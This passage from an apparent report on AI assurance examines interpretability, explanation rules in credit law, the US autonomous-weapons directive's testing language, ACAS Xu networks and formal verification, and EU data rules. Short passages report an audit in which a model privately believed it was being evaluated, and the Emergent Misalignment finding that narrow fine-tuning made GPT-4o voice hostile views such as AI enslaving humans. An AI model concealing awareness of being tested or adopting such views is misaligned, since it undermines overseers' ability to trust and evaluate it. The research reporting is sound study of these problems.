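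The alternative is to examine the computation directly, as interpretability research aims to do. Anthropic's interpretability team used to work mainly towards a full account of how networks produce their behaviour, by breaking them into understandable components. In December 2026, Lindsey announced that the team now prioritises work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account has proved difficult, while tools that translate a model's internal activity into text have progressed faster. Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on these tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Google DeepMind's team had already described a similar change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

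*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one of these translation tools, the natural language autoencoder, which is built from two copies of the model under study. The first copy turns a set of the model's internal numbers into a written description. The second tries to recover the numbers from the description alone, and training rewards the pair when the recovered numbers are close to the originals. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that the model believed it was being evaluated when it had not said so, and other methods supported this finding.

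Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the training does not explicitly reward descriptions for being true or readable. A description could in principle contain false details and still help the second copy recover the numbers. An assessor would therefore need to see checks by independent methods before accepting such a description as the reason for an output.

In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued, as a working hypothesis, that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Almost no neurons in the last layer of an early image network had been easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after ordinary design improvements that left the network's size and training data unchanged. If the hypothesis is right, assessors could learn much more from inspecting a network, such as whether an engine model responds to vibration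 or to an irrelevant mark that identifies the airline. But a neuron's label would still describe what training had produced, rather than a requirement that the developers had set in advance and could test the neuron against.

### Explanations as a form of accountability

Supporters of explanation requirements can reply that accountability doesn't depend on a full account of the mechanism. When a bank refuses a loan, the applicant wants to know what to correct or dispute, and a regulator wants a statement it can hold the bank to. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, the US policy on autonomous weapons, also has an explainability clause.

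Credit law is the most developed example. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023) describes how the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 requires lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit. Congress expected this to discourage discrimination as well as inform applicants. An officer at one lender similarly argued that developers choosing variables for an algorithm have to ask whether they would be comfortable telling the world about them. That pressure affects developers' choices before any applicant receives an explanation, and it works without anyone having to trace a calculation through a network.

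But the law also requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered". One acceptable method is to name the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average. Suppose a points table gives an applicant 10 points for length of employment, where the average is 25, and 30 for credit history, where the average is 35. Length of employment is the main reason because the shortfall is 15 points, compared with 5 for credit history, and anyone can check this. In a neural network, the effect of length of employment may depend on credit history and everything else in the application, so there may be no fixed number of points to compare.

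Lenders can take the reasons from a simpler model fitted to imitate the network. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces the rule, warned that explanations from such "approximate models" might not be accurate enough. It added that lenders could not use the excuse that their technology was too complicated to understand. Some analysts think that many of these methods do comply, and others doubt that the notices are of much practical use to applicants. O'Shaughnessy also warns that explanations can mislead by describing only a small part of a complex system.

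The accountability argument is therefore strongest where someone can check the explanation against facts outside the model. A hospital can check a developer's description of the training data against the records and compare the validation results with results from its own patients. A saliency map that looks the same when the model's weights are random provides nothing to check. O'Shaughnessy finds that the credit rules have made lenders more cautious about complex algorithms and may have led them to prefer more interpretable models for important decisions.

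## A machine with listed states and faults that can be reprogrammed away

The US policy on autonomous weapons, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, asks for explainable technology, but its testing rules rely on a different picture of software, in which a weapon is always in one of a limited number of states. Engineers can list those states and quickly reprogram the weapon when it misbehaves. This picture is fairly accurate for the software that arms a missile but inaccurate for an image classifier, because retraining can change thousands of the classifier's answers without adding a state, and correcting one answer can make others wrong.

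### The 2012 and 2023 texts

The Department of Defense first issued *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* in 2012. In 2017 the department updated the job titles and references in it but left the testing rules alone. A new edition replaced it in January 2023.

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| How to test a changed system | A regression test of the software | The "best-available" methods, with automated tools where feasible |
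| What those tests must identify | New operating states and changes in the "state transition matrix" | New operating states and "other relevant changes" |
| A new or revised state | Tests of how the system behaves in it | The same, tailored to the state and as the director of operational testing decides |
| A changed matrix | May require new operational tests of the whole system | The same |
| AI components | No separate rule | Tests that the AI is robust and that its algorithms can be "rapidly reprogrammed on new input data" |
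| Proof before fielding | Tests of performance under realistic conditions | The same, plus proof that reprogramming can correct unintended behaviour in good time |
| Monitoring in service | No separate rule | Monitoring for changes in the environment, the data inputs and the use |

Both glossaries define operating state and the matrix in identical words. An operating state is "a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system", and the matrix describes the system's ability to move from one state to another. Only the 2012 glossary defines regression testing, as a search for new deficiencies that a software change has created.

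On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered another update to the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that Senator Ruben Gallego doubted whether anyone had analysed the risks of such a quick rewrite. In a letter to the defence secretary, Gallego (2026) asked what the department would do to limit those risks if the new text "compresses" testing. Congress may add its own instructions. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the House version of the annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to update the directive, and the Senate version is more specific about how.

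The update was still pending in late July. It is unclear whether the department has issued it since, so the 2023 edition is the latest one available to study.

### A missile as a finite-state machine

A finite-state machine has a fixed list of states, a starting state, and a rule that gives the next state for each combination of current state and event. For example, an imaginary missile circles over an area looking for enemy missile launchers. It starts in the Safe state. After launch it enters Search, where a camera and an image classifier examine the vehicles below. A ten-minute timer also starts then, and when it runs out the missile aborts and dives into empty ground.

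| From | To Safe | To Armed | To Search | To Attack | To Abort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | | Operator arms it | Never | Never | Never |
| Armed | Operator disarms it | | Launch | Never | Never |
| Search | Never | Never | | Classifier reports a launcher | Timer or operator |
| Attack | Never | Never | Never | | Operator |
| Abort | Never | Never | Never | Never | |

The design allows 6 of the 20 possible moves between different states and forbids the other 14. Testers can try to force every forbidden move, for example by sending a launch signal to a missile that is still in Safe.

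Listing the states also helps when the software changes. Suppose programmers let the missile return from Attack to Search if it loses sight of its target. One "never" in the table becomes a permitted move, which anyone comparing the old and new tables will notice at once. Testers then try the new move and discover that the timer restarts whenever the missile enters Search, so a missile that kept losing its target could fly on long after the ten minutes its commander expected. This is a serious fault because the directive requires a weapon to finish its engagements within the time its commander intends. If it can't, it must end them or ask an operator.

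All of this applies whether or not the missile contains a neural network. A weapon with a learned classifier still has a Safe mode, and somebody still has to check that it cannot attack from that mode.

### A new classifier inside the same state

Now suppose the developers retrain the classifier without changing the code. The missile has the same five states and six permitted moves, and it still goes from Search to Attack when the classifier reports a launcher. But the retrained classifier mistakes some milk tankers for launchers, which the old version did not. Comparing the tables of states and moves for the two versions would not reveal that the missile could now attack a milk tanker.

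Engineers cannot solve this by counting each picture as a state, because there are far too many possible pictures to list.

The directive's wording allows for retesting a changed classifier. Search is arguably a "revised" state if the classifier used in it has changed, and the directive then calls for more tests of the missile's behaviour in that state. The phrase "other relevant changes" could cover new weights too. Both editions also require tests of any further change to the system, whether or not it affects the states. A careful test office would therefore retest the classifier, but a hurried one could truthfully report that it had found no new states and no change in the matrix.

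### The other state transition matrix

Control engineers use the term "state transition matrix" for something else. Their state is a vector, meaning a list of quantities such as position and speed, and their matrix is a table of numbers for calculating the vector at a later time. For an object moving at a constant speed, the calculation after t seconds is

new position = position + t × speed

new speed = speed

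A missile that has travelled 1,000 metres at 200 metres a second will have travelled 1,400 metres two seconds later. The matrix holds the multipliers, which here are 1 and t in the first row and 0 and 1 in the second.

The word "vector" in the glossary suits this meaning, but the rest of the directive does not, because a moving missile would enter a new state at every instant and testers could hardly identify each one. A list of modes is the more natural reading. Under either reading, identifying the states would not reveal that the classifier had been retrained, because its weights do not affect the laws of the missile's motion. An engineer could include the weights in the vector, so that every retraining produced a new state, but this would only show that the weights had changed, which a checksum can show more easily.

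The directive does contain this picture, understandably, because its 2012 drafters were writing mainly about conventional software. Gregory Allen (2022), in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, gives the example of Harpy, a decades-old Israeli drone. Harpy needs no machine learning to circle for up to nine hours, detect a signal that matches its stored library of enemy radars, and attack the source.

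*DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023) dates the deep learning revolution to 2012, the year of the directive's first edition. Scharre, who led the group that drafted that edition, welcomes the freedom the 2023 text gives testers to choose their methods. The revisers also replaced the matrix with "other relevant changes" in the list of what tests must identify, which suggests they knew a list of states was incomplete. The remaining reference to the matrix looks like text carried over from the first edition, so it is weak evidence that anyone thought a neural network was a machine with listed states.

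### What "reprogrammed" could mean

The requirement that algorithms "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data" mixes up programming and training. Read charitably, "reprogrammed" means "retrained", since "on new input data" makes little sense otherwise.

"Reprogramming" also has an older meaning in US electronic warfare doctrine, where it refers to altering sensors, or the way forces use them, in response to changes in enemy equipment or signals. This works well for a stored library such as Harpy's. If the enemy introduces a new radar, technicians can add its signal without changing the entries for the old ones. The directive's drafters may have carried the familiar word over to AI, though the text contains no explanation of the phrase's origin.

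A neural network has no separate entry for milk tankers. Retraining it to recognise them changes weights that it also uses for other vehicles, so it may start to get those wrong. In the same way, one correction to the engine classifier removed a false alarm but made it miss a worn bearing. The rule on fielding requires officials to verify that a weapon can be reprogrammed fast enough for "timely correction of any unintended system behaviors" found in use. A demonstration of fast retraining shows that the developers can produce a new version in, say, three days, but officials need other tests to establish whether that version fixes the fault without introducing worse ones.

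Rapid retraining is still worth requiring, even if retraining sometimes causes new errors, because an enemy can repaint its lorries in an afternoon and a weapon that takes a year to retrain is a liability. The mistaken picture would do harm only if officials accepted proof that a system can be retrained quickly as proof that retraining had corrected the fault.

Some faults can be fixed locally, mostly by reprogramming in the literal sense. Programmers could add a rule that blocks the move from Search to Attack near a hospital. They could also raise the score that the classifier must reach before it reports a launcher. With the weights fixed, a higher threshold can only remove reports, so it cannot create a new false target, though the missile will miss more real launchers. Testers can check either change quickly, but neither makes the classifier better at telling a tanker from a launcher.

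### Fewer errors, but different ones

Suppose testers show two versions of the classifier the same 10,000 pictures. Version 1 makes 500 errors and version 2 makes 400, so accuracy has risen from 95% to 96%. The totals hide a good deal of movement:

| | Version 2 right | Version 2 wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 right | 9,350 | 150 | 9,500 |
| Version 1 wrong | 250 | 250 | 500 |
| Total | 9,600 | 400 | 10,000 |

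Version 2 fixed 250 of the old errors and added 150 new ones, which make up 37.5% of the errors it still makes. The general relation is

new errors = errors of version 2 − errors of version 1 + errors fixed

The same two totals would therefore appear if version 2 had fixed 100 errors and added none, or if it had fixed all 500 and added 400. Nobody can tell these cases apart without comparing the versions picture by picture.

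Suppose the developers retrained the model because version 1 mistook a type of tanker for a launcher in 60 of the pictures. Version 2 gets all 60 right, so the correction would look like a complete success in a report on the tanker problem. But if version 2 mistakes an ambulance for a launcher in 20 of its 150 new errors, the missile is probably more dangerous than before.

Several research groups have studied errors of this kind. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied people who make decisions with a model's advice and learn from experience when to trust it. They measured an update's compatibility as the share of the old version's right answers that the new version also gets right. In the missile example this is 9,350 ÷ 9,500, or about 98.4%. In tests on data about reoffending, deaths in hospital and credit risk, they found that ordinary retraining did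 not produce compatible updates. They also showed that an update can make the model more accurate but the team less accurate, because the new errors fall where people had learned to rely on the model. An operator who knows that version 1 is unreliable about tankers will check those reports, but has no reason to check reports of ambulances.

Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues (2020) found in *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* that new errors appear even when the data have not shifted, because training involves chance, for example in the starting weights. They also found that training on large datasets with many wrong labels often reduced compatibility even while accuracy rose.

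Developers can reduce the number of cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2021), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, called these cases "negative flips" and reduced them by giving extra weight in training to cases that the old model had got right. Bansal and colleagues likewise proposed penalising new errors during training. With these methods, a correction breaks fewer other cases, but an assessor would still have to count the flips that remain.

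The 2012 glossary defined regression testing as a search for these new deficiencies. The 2023 revisers dropped the term to give testers more freedom, but the old instruction was arguably better for a retrained classifier, provided that testers rerun a large set of pictures and check more than the listed modes. Even then, they can miss rare faults. If version 2 has a new fault that shows up in one picture in 20,000, a random test set of 10,000 will contain no example of it about 61% of the time.

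### A narrow change with broad effects

The new errors in the missile example concern the same task, but *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) found that training a language model on one narrow task can also change its behaviour on unrelated ones. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o (trained the finished model a little further) on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security holes without warning the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including statements that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers to the same questions.

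The broad change did not appear when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on computer security, so the content of the code was not the whole cause. A reviewer who examined only the code in the two training sets could easily have expected them to have the same effect.

The experiment by Betley and colleagues is limited evidence about weapons. GPT-4o is a general language model, and an image classifier that chooses between vehicle types can't output opinions about humanity. Betley and colleagues also trained the model to do something bad, whereas a military developer would be trying to remove a fault. But the experiment refutes the general assumption that a narrow change to the training data has a narrow effect. This result becomes more relevant to the directive if armed forces put language models into systems that select targets.

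### Monitoring the battlefield

The 2023 text is clearly better than the 2012 edition on changes outside the software. The 2012 edition required new tests when somebody changed the system, so the rule would not have applied if a frozen classifier trained on summer pictures encountered snow for the first time.

Under the 2023 edition, the military service that owns the weapon must also watch for changes in the weapon's operational environment that call for more testing. Before fielding, senior officials must verify that a monitoring regime covers "changes in operational environment, data inputs, and use" that could contribute to failures. Scharre connects the new monitoring duties with the brittleness of AI systems, their tendency to fail when conditions change. The drafters evidently thought that a weapon's performance could change even if its software stayed the same.

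Monitoring a weapon will be harder than monitoring a hospital device, though. A missile that hits a vehicle destroys itself and much of the evidence investigators need to tell whether the vehicle was a launcher or a tanker.

### Does every retraining need a new review?

Autonomous weapons outside a few exempt groups need a senior review. Under the 2023 text, two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon before formal development, and a slightly different group of three must approve it before fielding. In 2022 Allen wrote that no part of the department had tried to go through the earlier version of the review.

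Allen asked whether a weapon would have to go through review again each time it was retrained. If so, he warned that a formidable barrier could become "an insurmountable one", and that an outdated model might stay in a weapon because replacing it was too much trouble. He proposed that the senior review approve the method for producing new training data and the tests for each update, and list the new features that would trigger another review. This resembles the change control plans that the FDA accepts for medical devices, although Allen's own comparison was with the car industry.

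Under the 2023 text, a modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from the approved ones, so that it falls outside the scope of the earlier approval. Scharre calls this a particularly consequential addition. Routine retraining apparently does not require a new review, and requiring one would be hard to reconcile with the directive's demand for rapid reprogramming.

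But the directive defines neither "algorithm" nor "substantially". Retraining replaces only the weights, so program managers could disagree about whether the algorithm is the same or entirely different. Version 2 of the classifier seems like a minor update if judged by its extra percentage point of accuracy, but not if judged by its 150 new errors. The officials who grant an approval could resolve this by writing limits on retraining into its scope, as Allen suggested, but the directive doesn't require them to.

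In its 2026 memorandum, the White House calls for contracts to ensure that no company can "materially modify" an AI system that forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Suppliers will need to know whether sending out new weights counts as a material modification.

### How officers have misread the directive

In February 2021, Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against drones, said that under existing policy "you have to have a human within the decision cycle at some point". Allen replies that Pelini "is simply wrong". The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it has never required a human to approve each attack. It also exempts from senior review some supervised weapons that defend against incoming attacks, a category close to Pelini's own field.

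Allen's other example is less convincing. In April 2021 General Mike Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, said he would insist on a human in any decision to use lethal force against a person, and that he thought this was "well within our current policies". An officer can set a stricter rule than the policy requires and still comply with it. The clearer mistake was in the press report of his remarks, which described the requirement for a human decision-maker as official policy.

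The 2023 revision tried to prevent such confusion with a flowchart and a working group that advises on whether a weapon needs review. It also defined "specific target group", a term that Scharre thinks causes considerable confusion about which weapons count as autonomous. But Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that people still cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

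These are mistakes about what the policy allows, and an officer who understands neural networks perfectly could still make them. But they show how people can treat a short phrase as a summary of a whole document, even when the phrase appears nowhere in it. A busy test office could just as easily mistakenly treat the document's actual instruction to look for new operating states as a complete method of testing a retrained model.

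## A table of stored answers

Engineers who cannot list all of a classifier's states might hope to describe it by its answers instead. They would picture training as filling in a table of inputs and answers, and inference as looking up the right row. An assessor who believed this would focus mainly on the data, because complete and correct examples would guarantee complete and correct behaviour.

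A lookup table stores an answer for each input on a list and returns it when that input arrives. Recorded to one decimal place, the engine readings have only 2,601 possible combinations, so the airline could replace its classifier with 2,601 entries marked "flag" or "pass". A technician could correct the entry for vibration 3 and power 2 without changing any other. The classifier has no entries to correct, because it calculates a score from its two weights for any readings, including 2.05 and 1.37, which are not on the list. Calculating answers between known examples is called interpolation.

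A model has memorised a training example if it gives the recorded answer without having learned anything that helps with similar cases. Large networks often memorise some examples and interpolate for the rest. Unlike a table, which can lack an entry for an input, a network will compute an answer for any input of the right size, even if someone gives a chest X-ray to a model that recognises lorries.

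The FDA listed static lookup tables beside complex classifiers as examples of locked algorithms, and both do repeat their answers. But nobody can list an image classifier's inputs. A common picture size is 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel and 256 levels for each value, so the number of possible pictures is

256^(224 × 224 × 3) = 256^150,528 ≈ 10^362,507

Most of these images would look like static, but leaving those out still leaves too many to store. If each of 300 pixels in a single X-ray can either stay the same or be one level brighter, there are about 10^90 versions of that X-ray, and no radiologist could tell them apart.

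### An aircraft system that really is a table

The picture is literally true of ACAS X, the newer of the collision avoidance systems. The older one, TCAS, tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Engineers wrote its logic by hand over many years, and according to *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (2010), the logic came to include "heuristic rules whose justification has been lost". The designers of ACAS X replaced the rules with a large table of numbers.

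Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, explain how the designers fill in the table. They divide encounters into discrete states, such as "same altitude, 20 seconds to a possible collision". For each instruction the system could give, they specify how likely each next state is. They also set costs, with a large one for a near collision and small ones for disturbing the pilot or reversing an instruction. A method called dynamic programming then works backwards from the moment of the possible collision:

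cost of an instruction = cost of issuing it + average of the lowest costs in the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities

In a toy version, a collision carries a penalty of 100 and any instruction a penalty of 1. Without an instruction, the aircraft keeps its altitude relative to the other aircraft 80% of the time, drifts up one step 10% of the time, and drifts down one step 10% of the time. After "climb", it rises one step 80% of the time and stays put 20% of the time, because pilots sometimes respond late. "Descend" works the same way in the opposite direction.

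One step before the possible collision, at equal altitude, giving no instruction costs 0.8 × 100 = 80 and "climb" costs 1 + 0.2 × 100 = 21. If the aircraft is already one step above the other, "climb" costs only 1. These results supply the numbers for equal altitude one step earlier:

| Instruction | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 × 21 + 0.2 × 1 | 17 |
| Climb | 1 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 21 | 6 |
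| Descend | The same, by symmetry | 6 |

The table stores all three costs, and the system in the aircraft picks the lowest. The real problem needed up to 10 million states, but a desktop computer could fill in the table in about ten minutes. Nobody wrote the individual answers, and some of them surprised people who had worked on TCAS for years. For instance, when two aircraft are at nearly the same altitude, it can be best to wait until it is clear which will end up higher before telling either one to climb.

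### Did machine learning produce ACAS X?

The FAA describes the risk models in ACAS X as "developed through machine learning". MGHPCC's *ACAS X*, a web page from a Massachusetts computing centre, uses the same term. The term fits poorly with the designers' account, which describes dynamic programming. This method calculates the best choice from probabilities and costs that people have supplied, and does not fit weights to examples.

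The designers did use data. They replayed radar recordings of more than 100,000 real encounters and simulated others from a statistical model of US airspace, and experts then adjusted the logic over six rounds of tests. Adjusting a system after comparing its results with data is a little like training, and reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, uses much of the same mathematics. So the FAA's use of the term is loose but not absurd.

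The phrase appears as an illustration in the introduction to the FAA's roadmap, and no requirement depends on it. But the phrase could mislead a manufacturer into citing ACAS X as a precedent for certifying a trained network. The designers of ACAS X could explain each number using the probabilities, costs and formula, which the maker of a neural network cannot do.

A full table can also contain bad answers. In simulations, Kochenderfer and colleagues found that ACAS X cut collision risk by 47% and alerts by 40% compared with TCAS. Yet it gave 38% more alerts when aircraft approached parallel runways. The table had entries for those encounters, but the designers had computed them from assumptions that did not fit, because they had not modelled that procedure. *Airborne collision avoidance with three-dimensional policy* (Corteguera, 2020) adds that the method must divide continuous quantities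 into steps and treat horizontal and vertical variables separately, which can reduce performance.

### Compressing the table into networks

ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, can also advise turns. Its turn table scores five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. Even after engineers removed entries to shrink it by a factor of 180, the table took up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for older certified avionics.

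Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, trained a neural network to imitate the table, using all 120 million grid points as training data and the stored scores as the right answers. When trained with a standard measure of error, the network produced accurate scores but often gave the wrong advice, because the best and second-best scores were often close. Where the table's advice was to turn, the network chose the same turn only 72% to 74% of the time. When the researchers put a heavier penalty on errors that could change the choice, agreement rose to between 90% and 94%.

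The resulting network needed 2.4 megabytes and differed from the table at 2.02% of the grid points, or about 2.4 million of them. But it did slightly better than the table in 1.5 million simulated encounters, with 1.27 near collisions per 10,000 encounters against 1.55. The network can outperform the table it copies because real encounters rarely fall exactly on a grid point. The table uses the nearest point, while the network's scores change smoothly between points.

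The single network took 50 times as long as the table to produce an answer, so Julian and colleagues divided the job among 45 smaller networks. The first set was less safe in simulation than an updated table. After two changes to the training, the networks had marginally fewer near collisions than the table but reversed their advice somewhat more often.

Averages like these can hide where the disagreements are. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues compared five of the 45 networks with the tables, point by point, in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026). The networks matched 92% to 99% of the entries marked clear of conflict, but only 57% to 70% of those that called for a turn. Part of the gap may come from different versions of the tables, since theirs have about 450 million points in all. The pattern is still plausible, because the regions where no turn is needed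 are large and uniform, and the boundaries between different turns are intricate.

### Proving things about a network

Engineers cannot test a network at every point between the grid points, but they can sometimes prove that it behaves correctly at all of them. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system has a stated property for every input in some range. An engineer can do this by hand for the engine classifier. To prove that it flags every engine with vibration of at least 3 and power of at most 2, the engineer only needs to check the lowest score in that range. The lowest score is 1.4, at vibration 3 and power 2, which is above the threshold of 1.

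A network is harder to check because its arithmetic depends on which ReLU neurons are on, and the 300 in each ACAS Xu network allow up to 2^300 combinations. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that can avoid trying most of them. The program looks for a counterexample, an input that breaks the property. It starts with trial values for all the neurons, lets some be temporarily inconsistent, and repairs them one at a time. It splits the problem into two cases, on and off, only when a neuron keeps needing repairs. If it rules out every case, the property holds.

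| Property | Networks tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| With a distant and much slower intruder, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | Proved for 41; ran out of time on 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1; false for 35 |
| With an intruder directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 for each | Proved for all |
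| Consistent advice in a particular region (four properties) | 1 for each | Proved |
| With large vertical separation, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Ran out of time |
| With large vertical separation after "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | False |

Katz and colleagues later judged the 35 failures acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice. The failure in the last row was a real disagreement with the table, and they planned to correct it by retraining the network. Checking the first property alone took about four and a half days of computing. The researchers used ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers, and acknowledged that their safeguards against rounding errors did not fully guarantee the results.

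Each of these proofs covers one piece of advice, but avoiding a collision takes a series of advisories, and each turn changes the next input. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) noted that there was still no proof that the ACAS Xu networks would prevent a collision from every starting position.

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) looked for such a proof but found near collisions, usually within a minute of computing. They had assumed perfect sensors, instant responses and an intruder flying in a straight line. In one case the aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's path, and the networks turned it back. But they looked for failures only in the networks, so the original tables might fail in some of the same encounters.

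The tables break some of the properties, so a network that copied a table perfectly would also copy its faults. When Boniol and colleagues checked the ten properties against the five tables, the first property failed on three of them, although Reluplex had proved it for 41 networks. The comparison is not exact, because that property is about a score and their method keeps only the winning advisory. Boniol and colleagues ask which should count as the truth about ACAS Xu, the table or the properties that engineers expected it to have.

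### Verification in 2025 and 2026

Verification tools have improved a good deal since Reluplex. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest on 25 sets of problems, still including the ACAS Xu networks. The winning program, α,β-CROWN, can handle image networks and transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The organisers award 10 points for a right answer and deduct 150 for a wrong one, a sensible ratio for safety work. They still call the verification of neural networks "an open problem". *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the 2017 Reluplex method to convolutional networks, a common type for images.

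Even with faster programs, engineers must still state the property they want to verify. For ACAS Xu, they can write "directly ahead" as a range of distances and angles, but nobody can write a formula for "this picture contains a missile launcher". Researchers therefore often verify a narrower property of image networks, such as that small changes to one particular picture leave the answer the same.

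### What assurance loses and gains

| | ACAS Xu table | ACAS Xu networks |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Over 2 gigabytes | Under 3 megabytes |
| Where an answer comes from | A stored entry, computed from stated probabilities and costs | A calculation with about 11,000 fitted numbers |
| Between grid points | The nearest entry | A fresh calculation, usually smoother |
| Correcting one answer | Change one entry | Retrain, then recheck the others |
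| Checking all the answers | Go through the entries | Use a solver, which may run out of time |

An assessor loses a good deal in moving from the first column to the second, a change made mainly to save memory. Some of that loss can be recovered. Bak and Tran rounded the networks' inputs to a fixed grid, so that the system "behaves like a large lookup table". They then proved the rounded system safe, under their ideal assumptions, for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof involved checking 3.7 million cases, which took about 32 minutes. It does not extend to slower aircraft or to the networks without rounding.

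The sacrifice may not have been necessary for ACAS Xu. Boniol and colleagues compressed each 944-megabyte table to less than 3 megabytes without changing any of its advice, by storing repeated patterns of decisions only once. Their version drops the scores, so it cannot yet handle encounters with several intruders. The method also needs a table to compress, and no such table exists for medical scans or photographs of vehicles.

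### Article 10 and complete data

The training data for the ACAS Xu networks covered every point on the grid, and it had no errors because the table was the standard the networks had to match. The single network still disagreed with the table at 2.4 million points, which counts against any rule that treats good data as a guarantee of good behaviour. A larger network would probably have matched the table more closely, but at some size it would have saved no memory.

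Article 10 of the EU AI Act, the most prominent rule about training data, requires the data used to train, validate and test high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, "free of errors and complete in view of the intended purpose". Developers must also look for gaps in the data and decide how to address them. The Act as adopted in 2024 would apply these duties from 2 August 2027 to AI in medical devices that need assessment by an outside body. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying that date to as late as August 2028.

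The table picture is easier to see in the first draft. In 2021 the Commission proposed that the data "shall be relevant, representative, free of errors and complete", but only a table can have literally complete data. The final wording ties completeness to the system's purpose, so a developer of an eye-screening device could reasonably satisfy it by covering the relevant cameras, age groups and stages of disease.

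Even the draft is weak evidence that the picture shaped the law. Representative data also help a model that interpolates, so the requirement does not depend on the picture. The Act's recitals also justify the requirement as a way to prevent discrimination, and EU data protection law already required personal data to be accurate. Legislators who thought good data were enough would have had little need for the Act's separate article on accuracy and robustness, which mentions inputs designed to make a model fail. The more likely mistake is for an assessor to treat a thorough data audit as proof that the model works.

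### Why good data are not enough

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization*, trained networks on 50,000 small pictures whose labels they had replaced at random, so that a frog might be labelled a lorry. The networks learned every label. On new pictures they did no better than guessing among the ten classes, whereas a network of the same design trained on the true labels got more than 85% right. This is good evidence for Article 10's concern with errors, because the wrong labels caused the drop in accuracy. It also shows that a perfect score on the training data does not show whether the labels were right.

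A model can also give the right answer for a training example and a wrong one for an almost identical input, known as an adversarial input. Katz and colleagues searched for adversarial inputs close to five chosen inputs to one ACAS Xu network. For three of the five, they proved that no change of up to 0.1 on the network's input scale, the largest they tried, would alter the advice. For the other two, a change of 0.05 was enough to alter it. The network had trained on a dense grid covering the whole range of encounters, so sparse data are not an obvious explanation.

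Several models can also fit the same data equally well but behave differently on other data, a problem called underspecification. Suppose every engine in the airline's records was running at power 2. A classifier with weights of 0.8 and −0.5 would flag any engine with vibration above 2.5, and so would one with weights of 0.4 and 0. They would give the same result for every record and every test at that power. But for a healthy engine with vibration 3 at full power, the first gives 2.4 − 2.5 = −0.1 and passes it, while the second gives 1.2 and raises a false alarm.

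In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues found the same thing in real systems. They trained several copies of a model that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, changing only the random numbers used in training. The copies scored similarly on ordinary test pictures, but their scores differed more on pictures from a type of camera missing from the training data. An audit of the training data could not have distinguished the copies, because they were all trained on the same data.

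### What the picture gets right

The missing camera and the missing power settings are gaps in the data, and filling them would help. If the airline added records of engines at full power, the second set of weights would produce false alarms during training, which the procedure would correct. Article 10 rightly requires developers to look for such gaps. Developers will not find every gap, and dataset shift can open new ones after release, but a rule that leads them to find the obvious ones is still worth having.

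Networks do store some of their training data. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues got the language model GPT-2 to reproduce more than 600 passages from its training text, some containing people's names and telephone numbers. A hospital that trains a model on patients' notes has good reason to check whether the model reproduces them before letting outsiders use it.

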